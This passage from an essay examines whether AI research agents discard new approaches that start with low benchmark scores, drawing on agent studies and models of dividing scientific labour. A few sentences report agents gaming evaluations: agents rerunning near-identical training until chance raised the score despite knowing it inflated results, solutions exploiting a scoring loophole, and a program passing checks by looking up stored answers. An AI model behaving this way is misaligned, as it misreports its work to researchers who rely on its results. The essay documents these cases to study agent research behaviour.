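A research agent can choose between approaches every five minutes, while a funder may do so once a year. The fourth premise of the pruning argument is that automated research allocates effort according to scores on existing benchmarks. Whether it does depends partly on the selection rules people build into these systems and partly on who decides what the systems work on.

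### How three systems treat a slow starter

Suppose the incumbent has an error of 1.00, and each trial spent on it lowers this by 0.0005. A newcomer starts at 1.25 but improves by 0.003 per trial. After n trials on each,

incumbent = 1.00 − 0.0005n  newcomer = 1.25 − 0.003n

After 100 trials, both have an error of 0.95. After 200, the incumbent's error is 0.90 and the newcomer's is 0.65. Real progress is much less steady, but the example is enough to compare selection rules. A patient rule would allow the newcomer those first 100 trials.

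In Karpathy's autoresearch, the agent would restore the old code after the newcomer's first run, because the newcomer's error of about 1.25 is worse than the incumbent's 1.00. The agent could propose the same idea again later, but it would have to start from the incumbent's code, so no improvement to the newcomer would carry over between attempts.

A person can avoid this by starting a separate run with the newcomer's code as the baseline. The loop would then compare the newcomer only with its own earlier versions, and at 12 trials an hour the newcomer would match the incumbent in a little over eight hours. The rule therefore eliminates a newcomer only when it competes with the incumbent for the same file.

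AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a collection of many programs. A language model rewrites one of them, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and the new program may become a starting point for later ones. Alexander Novikov and colleagues wrote in their description of the system that the collection combines ideas from two older methods, but they gave few details. We can only infer from those methods how the system would treat an approach that scores poorly at first but could improve later.

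MAP-Elites sorts programs by chosen features, such as length or running time, and keeps the best program of each kind. If the newcomer counts as its own kind, it stays in the archive however badly it scores, but it still needs trials. In an archive of 50 kinds, if each is equally likely to be the next starting point, the newcomer gets one trial in 50, so its first 100 trials take about 5,000 trials overall. Many systems are more likely to build on high scorers. If the chance of choosing a program is proportional to exp(−error/0.1), the newcomer's initial weight is e^(−2.5), or about 8 per cent, of that of a program at the incumbent's level. With 49 such programs in the archive, the newcomer gets about one trial in 600 until it begins to catch up.

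A new program must also differ from existing ones on the features the archive uses to sort programs. If the archive sorts only by length and running time, a new program that matches an existing one on both competes with it for a single place and is discarded immediately. Novelty search has the same difficulty when the description of a robot's behaviour leaves out the features that matter.

The other method divides the programs into separate populations, or islands, that evolve mostly on their own. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system by Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues, also used islands. Every four hours it emptied the half of its islands whose best programs scored lowest, and restarted each with a copy of a good program from a surviving island. A new kind of program with its own island would have up to four hours to improve without competition, and would be kept only if its score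 had risen enough by then. AlphaEvolve can also test new programs on easy cases first and reserve the harder tests for those that do well, which puts a program at a disadvantage if its strengths show only on hard cases.

The AI Scientist, developed by the company Sakana AI with university researchers, runs whole projects, from an idea to a finished paper that an automated reviewer scores. In the version that Yutaro Yamada and colleagues described in 2025, the system builds a tree of experiments in which each branch is a variant of the code. It tries to repair variants that crash. A language model then picks the best of those that run to build on, based on their scores, their plots and how training went.

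Here the new approach is usually the subject of the whole project, so it is compared mainly with other versions of itself. Scoring below the established approach does not end the project, and the low score may even be the finding. In 2025, reviewers for a workshop on negative results accepted a paper by the system about a training method that had not helped. But a project normally lasts for only a few dozen experiments. The new approach in the example would still be behind when the project's budget ran out, and it would not be developed further unless a later project took it up.

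Of the three, only autoresearch decides what to keep by a single score. A new approach that starts slowly has to wait in the archive, while the AI Scientist gives it a short but fairly protected trial. In all three, an agent must first propose the new approach.

### Newcomers that agents never propose

Studies mostly find few new approaches in the output of research agents. The agents may never have proposed any, may have proposed some but implemented them too badly for them to work, or may have implemented them properly but dropped them because of low early scores. Only the last of these is pruning. A more patient selection rule would not help if the agents never proposed a new approach.

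Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, compared methods designed by agents with 327 published entries by human researchers on six tasks, which included identifying birds in photographs and classifying emotions in text. For each task they broke the human methods down into modules, roughly the successive steps of a method, and listed the options that people had used for each module. The distance between two methods a and b is the number of modules in which they differ:

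d(a, b) = Σᵥ 1[aᵥ ≠ bᵥ]

Here aᵥ is the option that method a uses for module v, and the bracket is 1 if the options differ and 0 if they are the same. Six agents tried every task twice, once with access to the human papers and code and once without. Each of the 72 attempts could run for up to 24 hours on one graphics processor and produce up to ten solutions.

| Closest human method | Share of agents' methods |
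|---|---|
| Same in every module | 45.3% |
| Differs in one module | 28.4% |
| Differs in two or more | 23.1% |
| Does not fit the scheme | 3.2% |

Among the methods that fitted the scheme, only 4.7 per cent of the choices for individual modules did not appear in any human method. Ten of the 72 attempts equalled or beat the best human result, all by combining the predictions of several models. Eight of the ten were on the emotion task.

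An agent whose method matches a human one may still have been working outside the incumbent paradigm. If an agent had revived neural networks for photographs in 2005, its method would have counted as a copy of a human one. The agents' lack of variety is more informative. The solutions from one attempt typically contained only three or four different designs, and on an average task the five most common designs made up about 60 per cent of the agents' output. Agents with internet access searched for existing methods for their task in only 2 of 60 attempts, so most had little chance of coming across a neglected one.

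The 23 methods that did not fit the scheme are the study's closest examples of new paradigms. None ranked in the top quarter for its task. If each had an independent one-in-four chance of doing so, this would happen about once in 750 times, but successive solutions by one agent resemble each other, so the true odds are less extreme. Unfamiliar designs may perform worse at first, as the first premise holds, or these agents may have been bad at making them. Ten solutions in a day are too few to show whether any of the designs would have improved with further development.

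The specialised research system MLEvolve differed most from human methods, with 57 per cent of its designs differing in at least three modules. It ranked last when it had the human papers, but without them it tied with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which ran on the same language model.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for novelty in how agents improve programs. Seven models each attempted 36 tasks three times. Each task started from a correct but deliberately poor program, which the agent had 2 to 12 hours to improve. A language model sorted each model's best attempt at each task, 252 solutions in all, into eight categories, and the researchers checked by hand every solution it had labelled a new approach.

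Three solutions passed the check. One predicted the next frame of a video by estimating motion and shifting the picture accordingly, a use of familiar components that does not follow from standard approaches to the task. Another 111 solutions added several known techniques to a standard approach, and 16 exploited a loophole in the scoring.

Li and colleagues examined only the best-scoring attempt out of every three. That is reasonable for finding out what makes agents succeed, but it is a poor way to count new approaches if they usually score lower at first. Some may be among the 504 lower-scoring attempts, or among the versions that an agent tried and replaced.

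In both studies somebody else set the task, but in *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) let agents choose their own questions. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments for each, once working alone and once as a team of several copies. One model refused one paper, which left 415 proposals. Three language models acting as reviewers classified about 66 per cent of these as building on the paper, 24 per cent as checking one of its claims and 5 per cent as opening a new direction. About 44 per cent appeared on lists of obvious follow-up experiments that the models had written from the paper alone.

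The share of new directions is hard to interpret because Kanke did not compare it with what human researchers would have proposed. People also naturally build on a paper they have just read. The reviewers judged 126 of the proposals, nearly a third, to be unobvious and more than a check of the paper. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, made two thirds of these, so a shortage of new ideas may reflect particular models as much as research agents in general. Yang and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested older models.

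### Newcomers that agents implement badly

A good idea can also fail because the agent does not get it to work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report on InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. An agent has to invent a method for further training an existing language model. The target is a recent human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

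On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But its method slowed training, and at similar training times the figure was 15 per cent. The method also seems to have been a copy of earlier ones. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the result. An agent that does this is directing its effort by the score, but it isn't improving any approach, old or new.

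Newer models whose training data probably included SDPO also fell short of the human result, as did Fable 5 when it was given the text of the paper. A lack of ideas might explain the earlier shortfalls, but these models could not get the full benefit of an idea they already had.

Agents are much better at small jobs. Li and colleagues scored seven models from 0 to 1 on turning proposed changes into working code, and all seven scored at least 0.88. In Kanke's study, separate agents implemented the experiments and delivered 397 of the 415 at the first attempt. Making code run is evidently easier than tuning and debugging a new method until it performs as well as it can.

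In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the graders rejected both results. Kanke cites the study as evidence that agents are poor judges of when they have enough evidence. In a summary for general readers, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team contrasts these results with agents' progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. The graders had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have given them expertise or biased them.

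Bad implementation makes an early score less informative. Suppose an idea has a 20 per cent chance of being good. A properly implemented test gives a positive result 80 per cent of the time if the idea is good and 5 per cent of the time if it is bad. After one negative result, the chance that the idea is good is

0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.05

or 5 per cent. Now suppose that the agent implements the idea properly only 30 per cent of the time, and that a botched version of a good idea does no better than a bad idea. A good idea then gets a negative result with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.725, and the chance that the idea is good falls only to 16 per cent. Repeating the test with the same bug in the code would tell the agent almost nothing more. Someone who reads the score as if the implementation were sound will drop the idea much too readily.

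### Newcomers that agents drop for a low score

The clearest example of an agent abandoning a good method comes from InnovationEval. Claude Fable 5.1, a successor of Fable 5 that had probably seen the SDPO paper, began to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Human researchers had already shown that the method works, so the early results misled the agent. But the agent had probably got those results because it implemented SDPO poorly, so the example mixes pruning with bad execution. SDPO is also a single training technique, much narrower than neural networks or kernel methods.

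In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more general tendency to narrow the search. They gave four agents the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, from forecasting carbon in ecosystems to detecting dead trees in aerial pictures. Each agent had 12 hours and eight graphics processors to improve on them. On every benchmark, at least one agent succeeded, and Claude Opus 4.6, the best on average, improved the scores by 10.4 per cent. The agents usually tried varied ideas early in a run, then settled on one that worked and adjusted it for the remaining time. One typical agent found within an hour that an activation function (the nonlinear function in a network's units) helped, then mostly tuned learning rates and random seeds.

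Zhong and colleagues call this exploration collapse. It resembles pruning, since an early success crowds out ideas that have not yet done well. It can also be sensible, because the agent was told to improve its final score, and with 11 hours left and a promising result, tuning may be the surest way to do that.

The collapse is fairly easy to reduce. Zhong and colleagues wrote three short sets of instructions. The first told the agent to read widely and play a "crazy research scientist" who looks down on routine tuning, the second covered efficient use of the processors, and the third made the agent stop every hour to check whether it was still trying anything creative. With all three, Opus's average improvement rose from 10.4 to 20.1 per cent and Codex's from 4.4 to 8.1 per cent. On a benchmark on electricity flow through a grid, Opus trained the network directly on how well its answers obeyed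 the laws of circuits, rather than merely having it imitate worked examples. This cut the error by 91 per cent, compared with 64 per cent without the instructions.

Nobody can tell how much of the gain came from bolder ideas, because the instructions also improved hardware use. The bold ideas that raised the average must have produced gains within 12 hours. An hourly reminder to be creative may lead to more new approaches without protecting any that perform worse than existing ones for a hundred trials.

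An agent's memory can act like a selection rule. Li and colleagues interrupted runs about halfway through and continued each one twice, once with the agent's notes and history and once with a fresh copy of the agent that received the same program but no record of how it was developed. For six of the seven models, the next version was better on average with the record, by between 0.04 and 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale. The record helped agents avoid repeating known failures and losing settings they had already tuned. Less often, it preserved a premature conclusion or kept the agent close to a mediocre solution. A record of failed ideas is useful as long as the ideas were actually bad, but an agent that tests a good idea badly will record it as a failure too.

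Li and colleagues also had a language model improve the software that surrounds a research agent and manages its instructions. One addition had the agent check, after every five saved versions, whether progress had stalled, and try a larger change if it had. On one task the agent then rewrote its program in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

Kanke's agents ranked their own experiments before anyone ran them. All the experiments were then run regardless of rank, but the rankings suggest which ones would have been dropped if fewer could be run. In 47 per cent of cases an agent's first choice was the experiment it had written down first, which was often an obvious one. First choices passed the test the agent had set for them 47 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for last choices. An agent limited to one experiment would therefore tend to run a safe one. But the agents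 ranked unobvious experiments that went beyond the paper first about as often as would happen by chance, so their rankings were not biased against such experiments. Models that had not proposed the experiments ranked these slightly lower, on average, than the agents did.

This is thin evidence for pruning: one abandoned training technique, a habit of narrowing down during 12-hour runs, and a few cases in which an agent's memory misled it. None of these studies tested whether the ideas that agents dropped would have caught up with more work. Researchers could test this by adapting the method of splitting a run in two. They would return to the point where an agent abandoned an idea, make a copy of the agent continue with it for another hundred trials, and compare the copy's result with the original agent's. If the copies almost never did better, the agents would have been right to abandon those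 ideas.

### Searches that are judged at the end

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science since Subhash Khot proposed it in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each point is given a colour and each rule links two points, so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. It states that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some colouring satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles where no colouring satisfies more than a tiny share. NP-hard means at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The conjecture implies that for many practical optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard.

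Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. AI systems can therefore produce new approaches to very hard problems, and the low rates of novelty in the studies of agents do not reflect a general limit on AI. Those studies gave publicly available models fairly short tasks on which a known technique was often good enough. A system has much more reason to try a new one on an open conjecture that known techniques have failed to settle.

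OpenAI released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that accepts or rejects each step by the rules of logic. Lean does not compare the proof with earlier work, so an unfamiliar construction passes as easily as a familiar one. But if a research agent kept only the changes that increased the number of conjectures it had proved, it would discard every partial argument, because the count would stay at zero until the last step. Something other than such a count must have kept the search going. The search may still have abandoned many good approaches, which the finished proof would not show.

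Machine learning cannot copy this entirely, because only measurement, not a logical check, can show whether one method recognises photographs better than another. But researchers can wait until a method is finished before measuring it. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap*, did something close to this with algorithms for designing computer chips. One professor and seven students at Fudan University in Shanghai ran eight trials, several on topics they knew little about. They set a demanding goal for each trial and let the agents decide how to reach it.

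An agent could spend hours on an approach that looked bad, because only results were judged against the goal, not the steps towards them. In some trials the agents had to work for at least eight hours. Some instructions said that the goal was achievable, and others added that familiar approaches could not reach it, to steer the agents away from them. A separate evaluator, which the agents could not alter, judged the finished proof or program.

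In one trial, the agents looked for ways to connect a starting point on a chip to many other points using only horizontal and vertical wires. Sharing wires reduces the total length but can lengthen the path to an individual point. A counterexample disproved the agents' first proposed guarantee, but within about five hours they found a construction that keeps both lengths within twice their theoretical minimum. In another trial, they proved that an existing tool for simplifying circuits needed only 31 of its 40 operations.

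Other trials failed. In placement, which means deciding where each component goes on the chip, the agents produced several useful parts but missed the goal of a 5 per cent improvement over existing tools on both sets of tests. In another trial, an early program passed hundreds of checks by looking up stored solutions, which the researchers discovered only when they tried inputs with no stored solution. Judging only the end result is therefore safe only if the final test is a good one. The placement failure also shows that under this method the comparison with mature tools is only postponed, so a new approach that needed a year of work would still have failed.

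Zhu and colleagues did not run the same problems with a score at every step, so their trials do not establish that leaving the route open explains the results. They also chose the questions themselves and sometimes suggested a direction. In the circuit trial, 4 of the 16 interventions they singled out stopped the agents from spending time on unnecessary reviews. The trials do show that agents can have a good deal of freedom in how they reach a fixed goal, and that a small university group has the means to run such a system.

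### Who sets the direction

The fourth premise concerns whole approaches, which a research agent can abandon only if it has the authority to choose between them. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of a language model of that name, includes a study of who made such choices, based on 769 task records from 56 people who worked on the model. Nearly all of them used AI agents. For methods and settings, AI proposed the option that a human then selected in 55.4 per cent of decisions. For the goals or scope of a task, AI's share of proposals was only 16.9 per cent. Humans made the final choice in 85.5 per cent of decisions about methods and 93.4 per cent of those about goals.

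Most of the agents' proposals were variations within a direction that a researcher had already chosen. The records come from a single project and are the participants' own accounts, and people may overstate their part in decisions. But Kanke cites a wider assessment by the evaluation group METR, which looked at agents inside four leading AI companies in February and March 2026. It found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

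In the Atria Dawn project, the number of actions agents took per human instruction rose from 11 to 28.5 in about four weeks for the median participant. Each human choice therefore determines more automated work. If a researcher picks the incumbent and a benchmark, an agent with a rule like autoresearch's will keep improving the incumbent's score and will probably discard any newcomer it tries after five minutes. Within such a run, new paradigms are indeed judged by the old paradigm's benchmark. In 2026, whether to start another run for the newcomer was still mostly up to people, who may look at the same scores when they decide.

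## Whether automation would leave room for rival approaches

Neural networks survived their unpopular years because banks, a Canadian research institute and a few stubborn academics supported them for reasons that did not depend on conference reviewers. The fifth premise of the pruning argument is that a new paradigm with low benchmark scores would get no such support in automated research. Whether this is true depends partly on how the people who run research agents divide work among the agents. Philosophers of science have used simple mathematical models to study the same problem for human scientists.

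### Dividing the work

A scientific community often has reason to pursue the less promising of two approaches, even though a scientist working alone may have little. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who all want to find the structure of one important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or guess at the structure and build models. Everybody agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so everybody uses them. If model-building was the only method that would have worked, they never find the structure.

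Suppose that n people using X-rays have a chance of 0.7(1 − 0.8ⁿ) of succeeding, and that m people building models have a chance of 0.3(1 − 0.8ᵐ). Each extra person then adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods could not both succeed. If they instead succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − [1 − 0.7(1 − 0.8ⁿ)] · [1 − 0.3(1 − 0.8ᵐ)]

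Kitcher also considered approaches that need a critical mass of workers. A team's chance of success is then p(3x² − 2x³), where p is the highest chance the approach can offer (0.7 or 0.3 here) and x is the team's size divided by the number of people needed to reach p. The table gives P for 20 people in both cases.

| Using X-rays | Building models | P if early workers add most | P if each approach needs 20 people |
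|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 14 | 6 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.45 |

When the first people to join an approach add the most to its chance of success, the best split of 20 people is 14 and 6. The twentieth person using X-rays raises that team's chance by only 0.002, while one person building models has a 0.06 chance. When each approach needs 20 people, any split of a group of 20 lowers P. Forty people could fully staff both approaches, and P would be 0.79.

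Kitcher found that ambition can lead researchers to divide themselves between approaches in nearly the best way. If everyone working on a successful approach has an equal chance of winning a prize, some people will leave the crowded approach for the neglected one. When the first people to work on an approach add the most, the researchers settle into groups of 16 and 4, which is only half a percentage point worse than the best split. When an approach needs a critical mass, nobody gains by switching alone, but the head of a laboratory can move the whole group.

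Copies of a research agent that all try to raise one score do not compete for prizes, so left to themselves they would behave like the chemists who all used X-rays. But the people running them can assign 6 of every 20 to something else. Having more workers also strengthens the case for doing so. With 200 workers, moving 20 of them to the weaker approach barely weakens the stronger one and raises P from 0.70 to 0.79 in both versions of the example. This holds only if the extra workers can do extra work. If they share a fixed number of graphics processors, a laboratory with ten times as many agents may have no more computing power to divide between approaches.

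The model also assumes the odds are known, but nobody knows them for a real newcomer. On a project page called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly weakening two key assumptions of Kitcher's model qualitatively changes its behaviour. The model gives a good reason to divide the work when returns diminish, but not to choose any particular ratio.

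### Who sees whose results

Agents in one laboratory can share every result at once, but *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) showed that this can be a drawback. In its example, four medical researchers choose between an established treatment and a new one. They put the chance that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each works on the treatment he or she thinks is better, so only the last two produce evidence about the new treatment.

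Suppose the new treatment is better, but both optimists get discouraging results. Each discouraging result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so anyone who sees both should multiply the odds in its favour by (0.4/0.6)², or about 0.44. Even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls from 0.66 to 0.46. All four researchers now prefer the established treatment, so nobody tests the new one again or discovers the mistake. The chance that both results are discouraging is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 0.56 and she would have tried the new treatment again.

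Zollman then simulated small groups on a computer. In some, everyone saw all the results. In others, the researchers formed a circle and each saw only the results of two neighbours. The circles settled on the better treatment more often, because a run of unlucky results discouraged only a few people at a time, but they took much longer.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings in their 2017 paper, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* Zollman had set the established treatment's success rate at 50 per cent and the new one's at 50.1 per cent. In groups of ten, the circle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment's rate was 51 per cent, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. It also shrank in large groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, those who shared everything reached the right answer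 in 99.12 per cent of runs, after 20 rounds on average. The circle always reached it, but took 1,977 rounds. Less communication therefore helps only when a small group with little data has to choose between nearly equal options. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think it is better to share the data and have some researchers keep testing both options regardless.

A laboratory with thousands of agents and plenty of data could still miss a new approach's potential, even though it looks safe by this standard. More data bring the group closer to the truth about the new treatment because the treatment's success rate is fixed, but a new approach's score rises with work. A thousand agents who test its first version will correctly agree that it is worse than the incumbent, and may never find out how much it could have improved.

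Researchers in these models also start with randomly chosen opinions, so a large group almost certainly includes some who favour the new treatment. If 100 people each have an independent one-in-two chance of favouring it, the chance that none of them does is less than 1 in 10³⁰. If they are exact copies who share one opinion, that chance is one in two, and changing who sees whose results makes no difference.

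### Many copies of one judgement

Real copies of a language model do not all give the same answer, because their output is partly random and they can start from different material. To measure how much their ideas vary, Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave agents sets of five related machine learning papers and asked for new research ideas. The instructions for one type of agent called for something "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Four types of agent, each run with six language models, produced 37,802 usable ideas.

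Tang and Yang converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, with 1 as the highest similarity. The models' ideas within the same research area had an average similarity of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.77 for human papers. Ideas from different models resembled each other almost as much as ideas from a single model, so a laboratory would gain little variety by mixing models. The models' ideas were also more similar to the five starting papers than were later human papers that cited at least two of the five.

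An expanded version of the study covers 219,655 ideas in 12 fields and finds a smaller difference, with the agents' ideas spanning a range 7.5 per cent narrower than that of human papers. Only 10.5 per cent of the ideas addressed a question that was not in the starting papers, but 90.4 per cent proposed a method that was not in them. Neural networks were also a new method for an old question when they were applied to image recognition, but a method can be absent from five starting papers without being new to the field.

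There are good reasons to doubt that this measures what agents can do. Five similar papers are a narrow starting point when a human author may have read hundreds. The six models in the original study were small, with at most 35 billion weights. Some of the similarity may come from a uniform writing style. The average also obscures rare exceptions, and a field may need only one agent in a thousand to propose the right new approach. But newer systems behave similarly. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) found that 78.4 per cent of their ideas combined elements of the papers they had been given.

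Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published from 1980 to 2025, for research that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as other scientists and received almost five times as many citations. But samples of AI papers covered a range of topics 4.63 per cent narrower than samples of other papers, and follow-on engagement between scientists was 22 per cent lower. AI research was concentrated in areas with plenty of data. New lines of research seldom have much data at first, so this pattern would put them at a disadvantage.

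The headline figure of nearly 5 per cent compares papers that use AI with papers that do not. Only 0.75 per cent of the papers used AI, so the figure cannot mean that AI has shrunk science as a whole by that much. Any set of papers chosen because they share a type of method would probably cover a narrower range of topics than the rest. The study also leaves out computer science and mathematics, and support vector machines, which do not set the direction of research, were among the most common AI methods in its sample.

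*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), by contrast, found that research using AI was more novel and more cited, though the effect depended on how scientists adopted it. The two findings are compatible, because individual papers can contain unusual combinations while the papers as a group cover fewer topics. Neither study observed agents choosing between approaches, but Hao and colleagues' results suggest that a tool can benefit each scientist who uses it and still narrow a field, as in Kitcher's example.

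### What agents could do for a newcomer

AI agents tend to settle on one idea and tune it for hours. This makes them poor at exploring, but it could be very useful to a new approach, which often scores low because nobody has tuned it. The incumbent's supporters can use agents too, but if both approaches get equal help, a newcomer that improves more with each trial should benefit more. However, a laboratory that distributes trials according to current scores will give a low-scoring newcomer fewer of them. Agents are also unreliable at this work, as Epoch AI's test of training methods showed.

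A human team may have to stop work on the established approach to try another, but a laboratory can have agents work on 50 new ones in parallel. This saves time but not computing, and some improvements cannot begin until earlier ones are finished.

A laboratory can also order its agents to differ. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested how well this works by having six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of AI. They divided each proposal into parts, such as its problem, its approach and its research plan, and measured how many of these parts similar proposals from the same group also contained. A score of 100 would mean no overlap, and rarer kinds of overlap counted for more. The results for one model, Qwen3.8-27B, were:

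| | Machine learning systems | Code generation | World models | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents choose freely | 32 | 46 | 37 | 18 |
| Agents get assigned topics | 74 | 67 | 66 | 59 |
| Assigned topics, and agents see earlier proposals | 78 | 67 | 66 | 64 |
| Human papers of 2026 | 85 | 87 | 84 | 88 |

Assigning topics therefore removes much of the repetition. The most varied group, from another model, scored 84.6 in machine learning systems, just below the human papers' 85.0. But topics were assigned roughly in proportion to how often researchers had already published on them, with extra weight for recent years. This spreads agents across a field much as its human researchers are spread, and most of those researchers work within the incumbent paradigm. A laboratory that wanted new paradigms would have to assign neglected topics more often than this method does.

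More variety did not bring the proposals much closer to what researchers went on to publish. In a blind review, 11 reviewers rated the likely success of the agents' most unusual proposals, those that matched no human paper, at 47 out of 100, compared with 72 for human papers that no agent's proposal matched. These ratings are forecasts, and the reviewers may have been biased because they correctly suspected AI authorship in 86 per cent of their reviews of agents' proposals. Their high ratings for the unmatched human papers show that they did not simply dislike unfamiliar ideas.

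It should be easier to make AI agents persist with a neglected approach than to make them invent one. A person who already knows of such an approach can tell 50 agents to work on it for a month, whatever its benchmark scores. The agents don't have to believe in it, and they have no careers to lose if it fails. But someone still has to identify the approach and pay for the agents' work.

### Protecting slow starters

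Some rules could keep a new approach in development without relying on one person's enthusiasm. A laboratory could judge an approach by its rate of improvement as well as its current score. That would have favoured the early weather networks, but measuring a rate reliably takes far more testing than a single comparison. The rule fails when an approach's promising early improvement levels off. An agent rewarded for improvement could also cheat by starting from a deliberately bad version, so the laboratory would have to tune every approach to a minimum standard before measuring.

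Setting aside a fixed share of computing is simpler. In Kitcher's example with diminishing returns, suppose the laboratory reserves 2 of the 20 workers for the weaker approach. If that approach turns out to be worthless, the overall chance of success falls by about half a percentage point. If its chance is 0.3, as assumed, the overall chance rises by 2.9 points. The reserve therefore raises the expected chance of success if the probability that the approach is this good, rather than worthless, is above about 13 per cent. But if an approach needs 20 workers to make progress, two will achieve almost nothing, and the laboratory should concentrate the whole reserve on a few newcomers instead of dividing it among many.

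Each approach's funding from the reserve needs an end date, or the reserve will fill up with approaches that nobody is willing to drop. Three years would have been enough for the weather networks but much too short for the LSTM. It would be better for the laboratory to renew the funding if the newcomer reaches an agreed milestone, provided the milestone is not matching the incumbent's score. Someone also has to judge what counts as new, because supporters of the incumbent may relabel their own variations as newcomers to claim the money.

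An archive that keeps the best example of each kind of method takes very few resources and protects new methods from deletion. But those methods improve only if the laboratory also guarantees them trials, which takes far more resources. A really new method may not fit any kind defined in advance, while agents that define their own kinds could fill the archive with trivial variations.

Using several scores in parallel would let a new paradigm survive by doing well on a measure other than the old benchmark. Lotfi and colleagues, whose position paper criticises the dominance of benchmarks, suggest that conferences rank papers separately for benchmark performance and novelty, and accept the best from each list. This would require more reviewing and leave fewer places for papers with high benchmark scores. Too many lists would also admit too much worthless work. If each of five independent scores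 lets through 10 per cent of such work, 41 per cent of it will pass at least one.

Several scores can also all miss the same thing. *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, an essay by Djajadikerta, gives the example of William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London. Farr found that deaths were highest on low ground and blamed bad air, but the real cause was contaminated water from the Thames. Scoring theories against his records in a dozen ways would not have pointed to a microbe, because the records did not include one.

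Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez proposes a cheaper second score in *Position*. Researchers would state a specific pattern that should appear if their idea is right, then run a small experiment to detect it. For example, a method called mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportion. If the idea is right, the network's output should change roughly in a straight line as one image fades into the other. Small laboratories can run such tests, and a new method can pass one long before it wins on a benchmark. The LSTM's early memory tests were roughly of this kind. But an idea can produce the predicted pattern and still never be useful, so these tests are better for deciding which ideas to pursue for another year than for choosing a winner.

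Lotfi and colleagues also recommend choosing partly at random among papers that pass a basic quality check. Busy reviewers tend to rely on the same easily checked signals, such as benchmark scores, so their mistakes do not cancel out. A lottery among nearly equal candidates stops those shared mistakes from deciding every close case, and several research funders already use one. It sacrifices little quality, because the candidates it rejects are barely better than those it accepts. But because it covers only nearly equal candidates, it would not help a new method with twice the incumbent's error.

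A small lottery among rejected approaches would help such newcomers. It would also show how often rejected approaches would catch up if given a full trial, a measurement the pruning argument lacks. Suppose a laboratory picks 300 abandoned approaches at random and gives each a full trial. If none catches up, the laboratory can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of its rejects would have done so. If ten catch up, it is probably rejecting a good many approaches that would succeed. Most of the trials would fail, and trials of expensive approaches could cost too much to run. The result would also apply only to the kinds of approach the laboratory had originally tried.

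Finally, someone could build benchmarks from tasks that the established approach cannot be applied to. A new approach would then not have to outperform decades of refinement, and partial success would count as progress. Such tasks take effort to design, and supporters of the new approach may choose ones that suit their method but matter to nobody else, as with the LSTM's memory tests. Reading cheques was much better evidence for neural networks, because banks wanted the result whether or not it interested researchers.

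Of these measures, a reserve concentrated on a few newcomers, with some places filled by lottery, looks the most useful. Nobody has to predict winners, and the reserve produces evidence about whether it is worthwhile. Djajadikerta suggests testing ways of organising research directly by running populations of agents under different conditions and comparing the results, which nobody can do with human institutions. But the comparison would need its own measure of success, and using an existing benchmark would bring back the problem of judging new paradigms by old standards. Agents also cannot replay the rivalry of the 1990s fairly, because they already know that neural networks won.

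### Objections to protecting unpopular work

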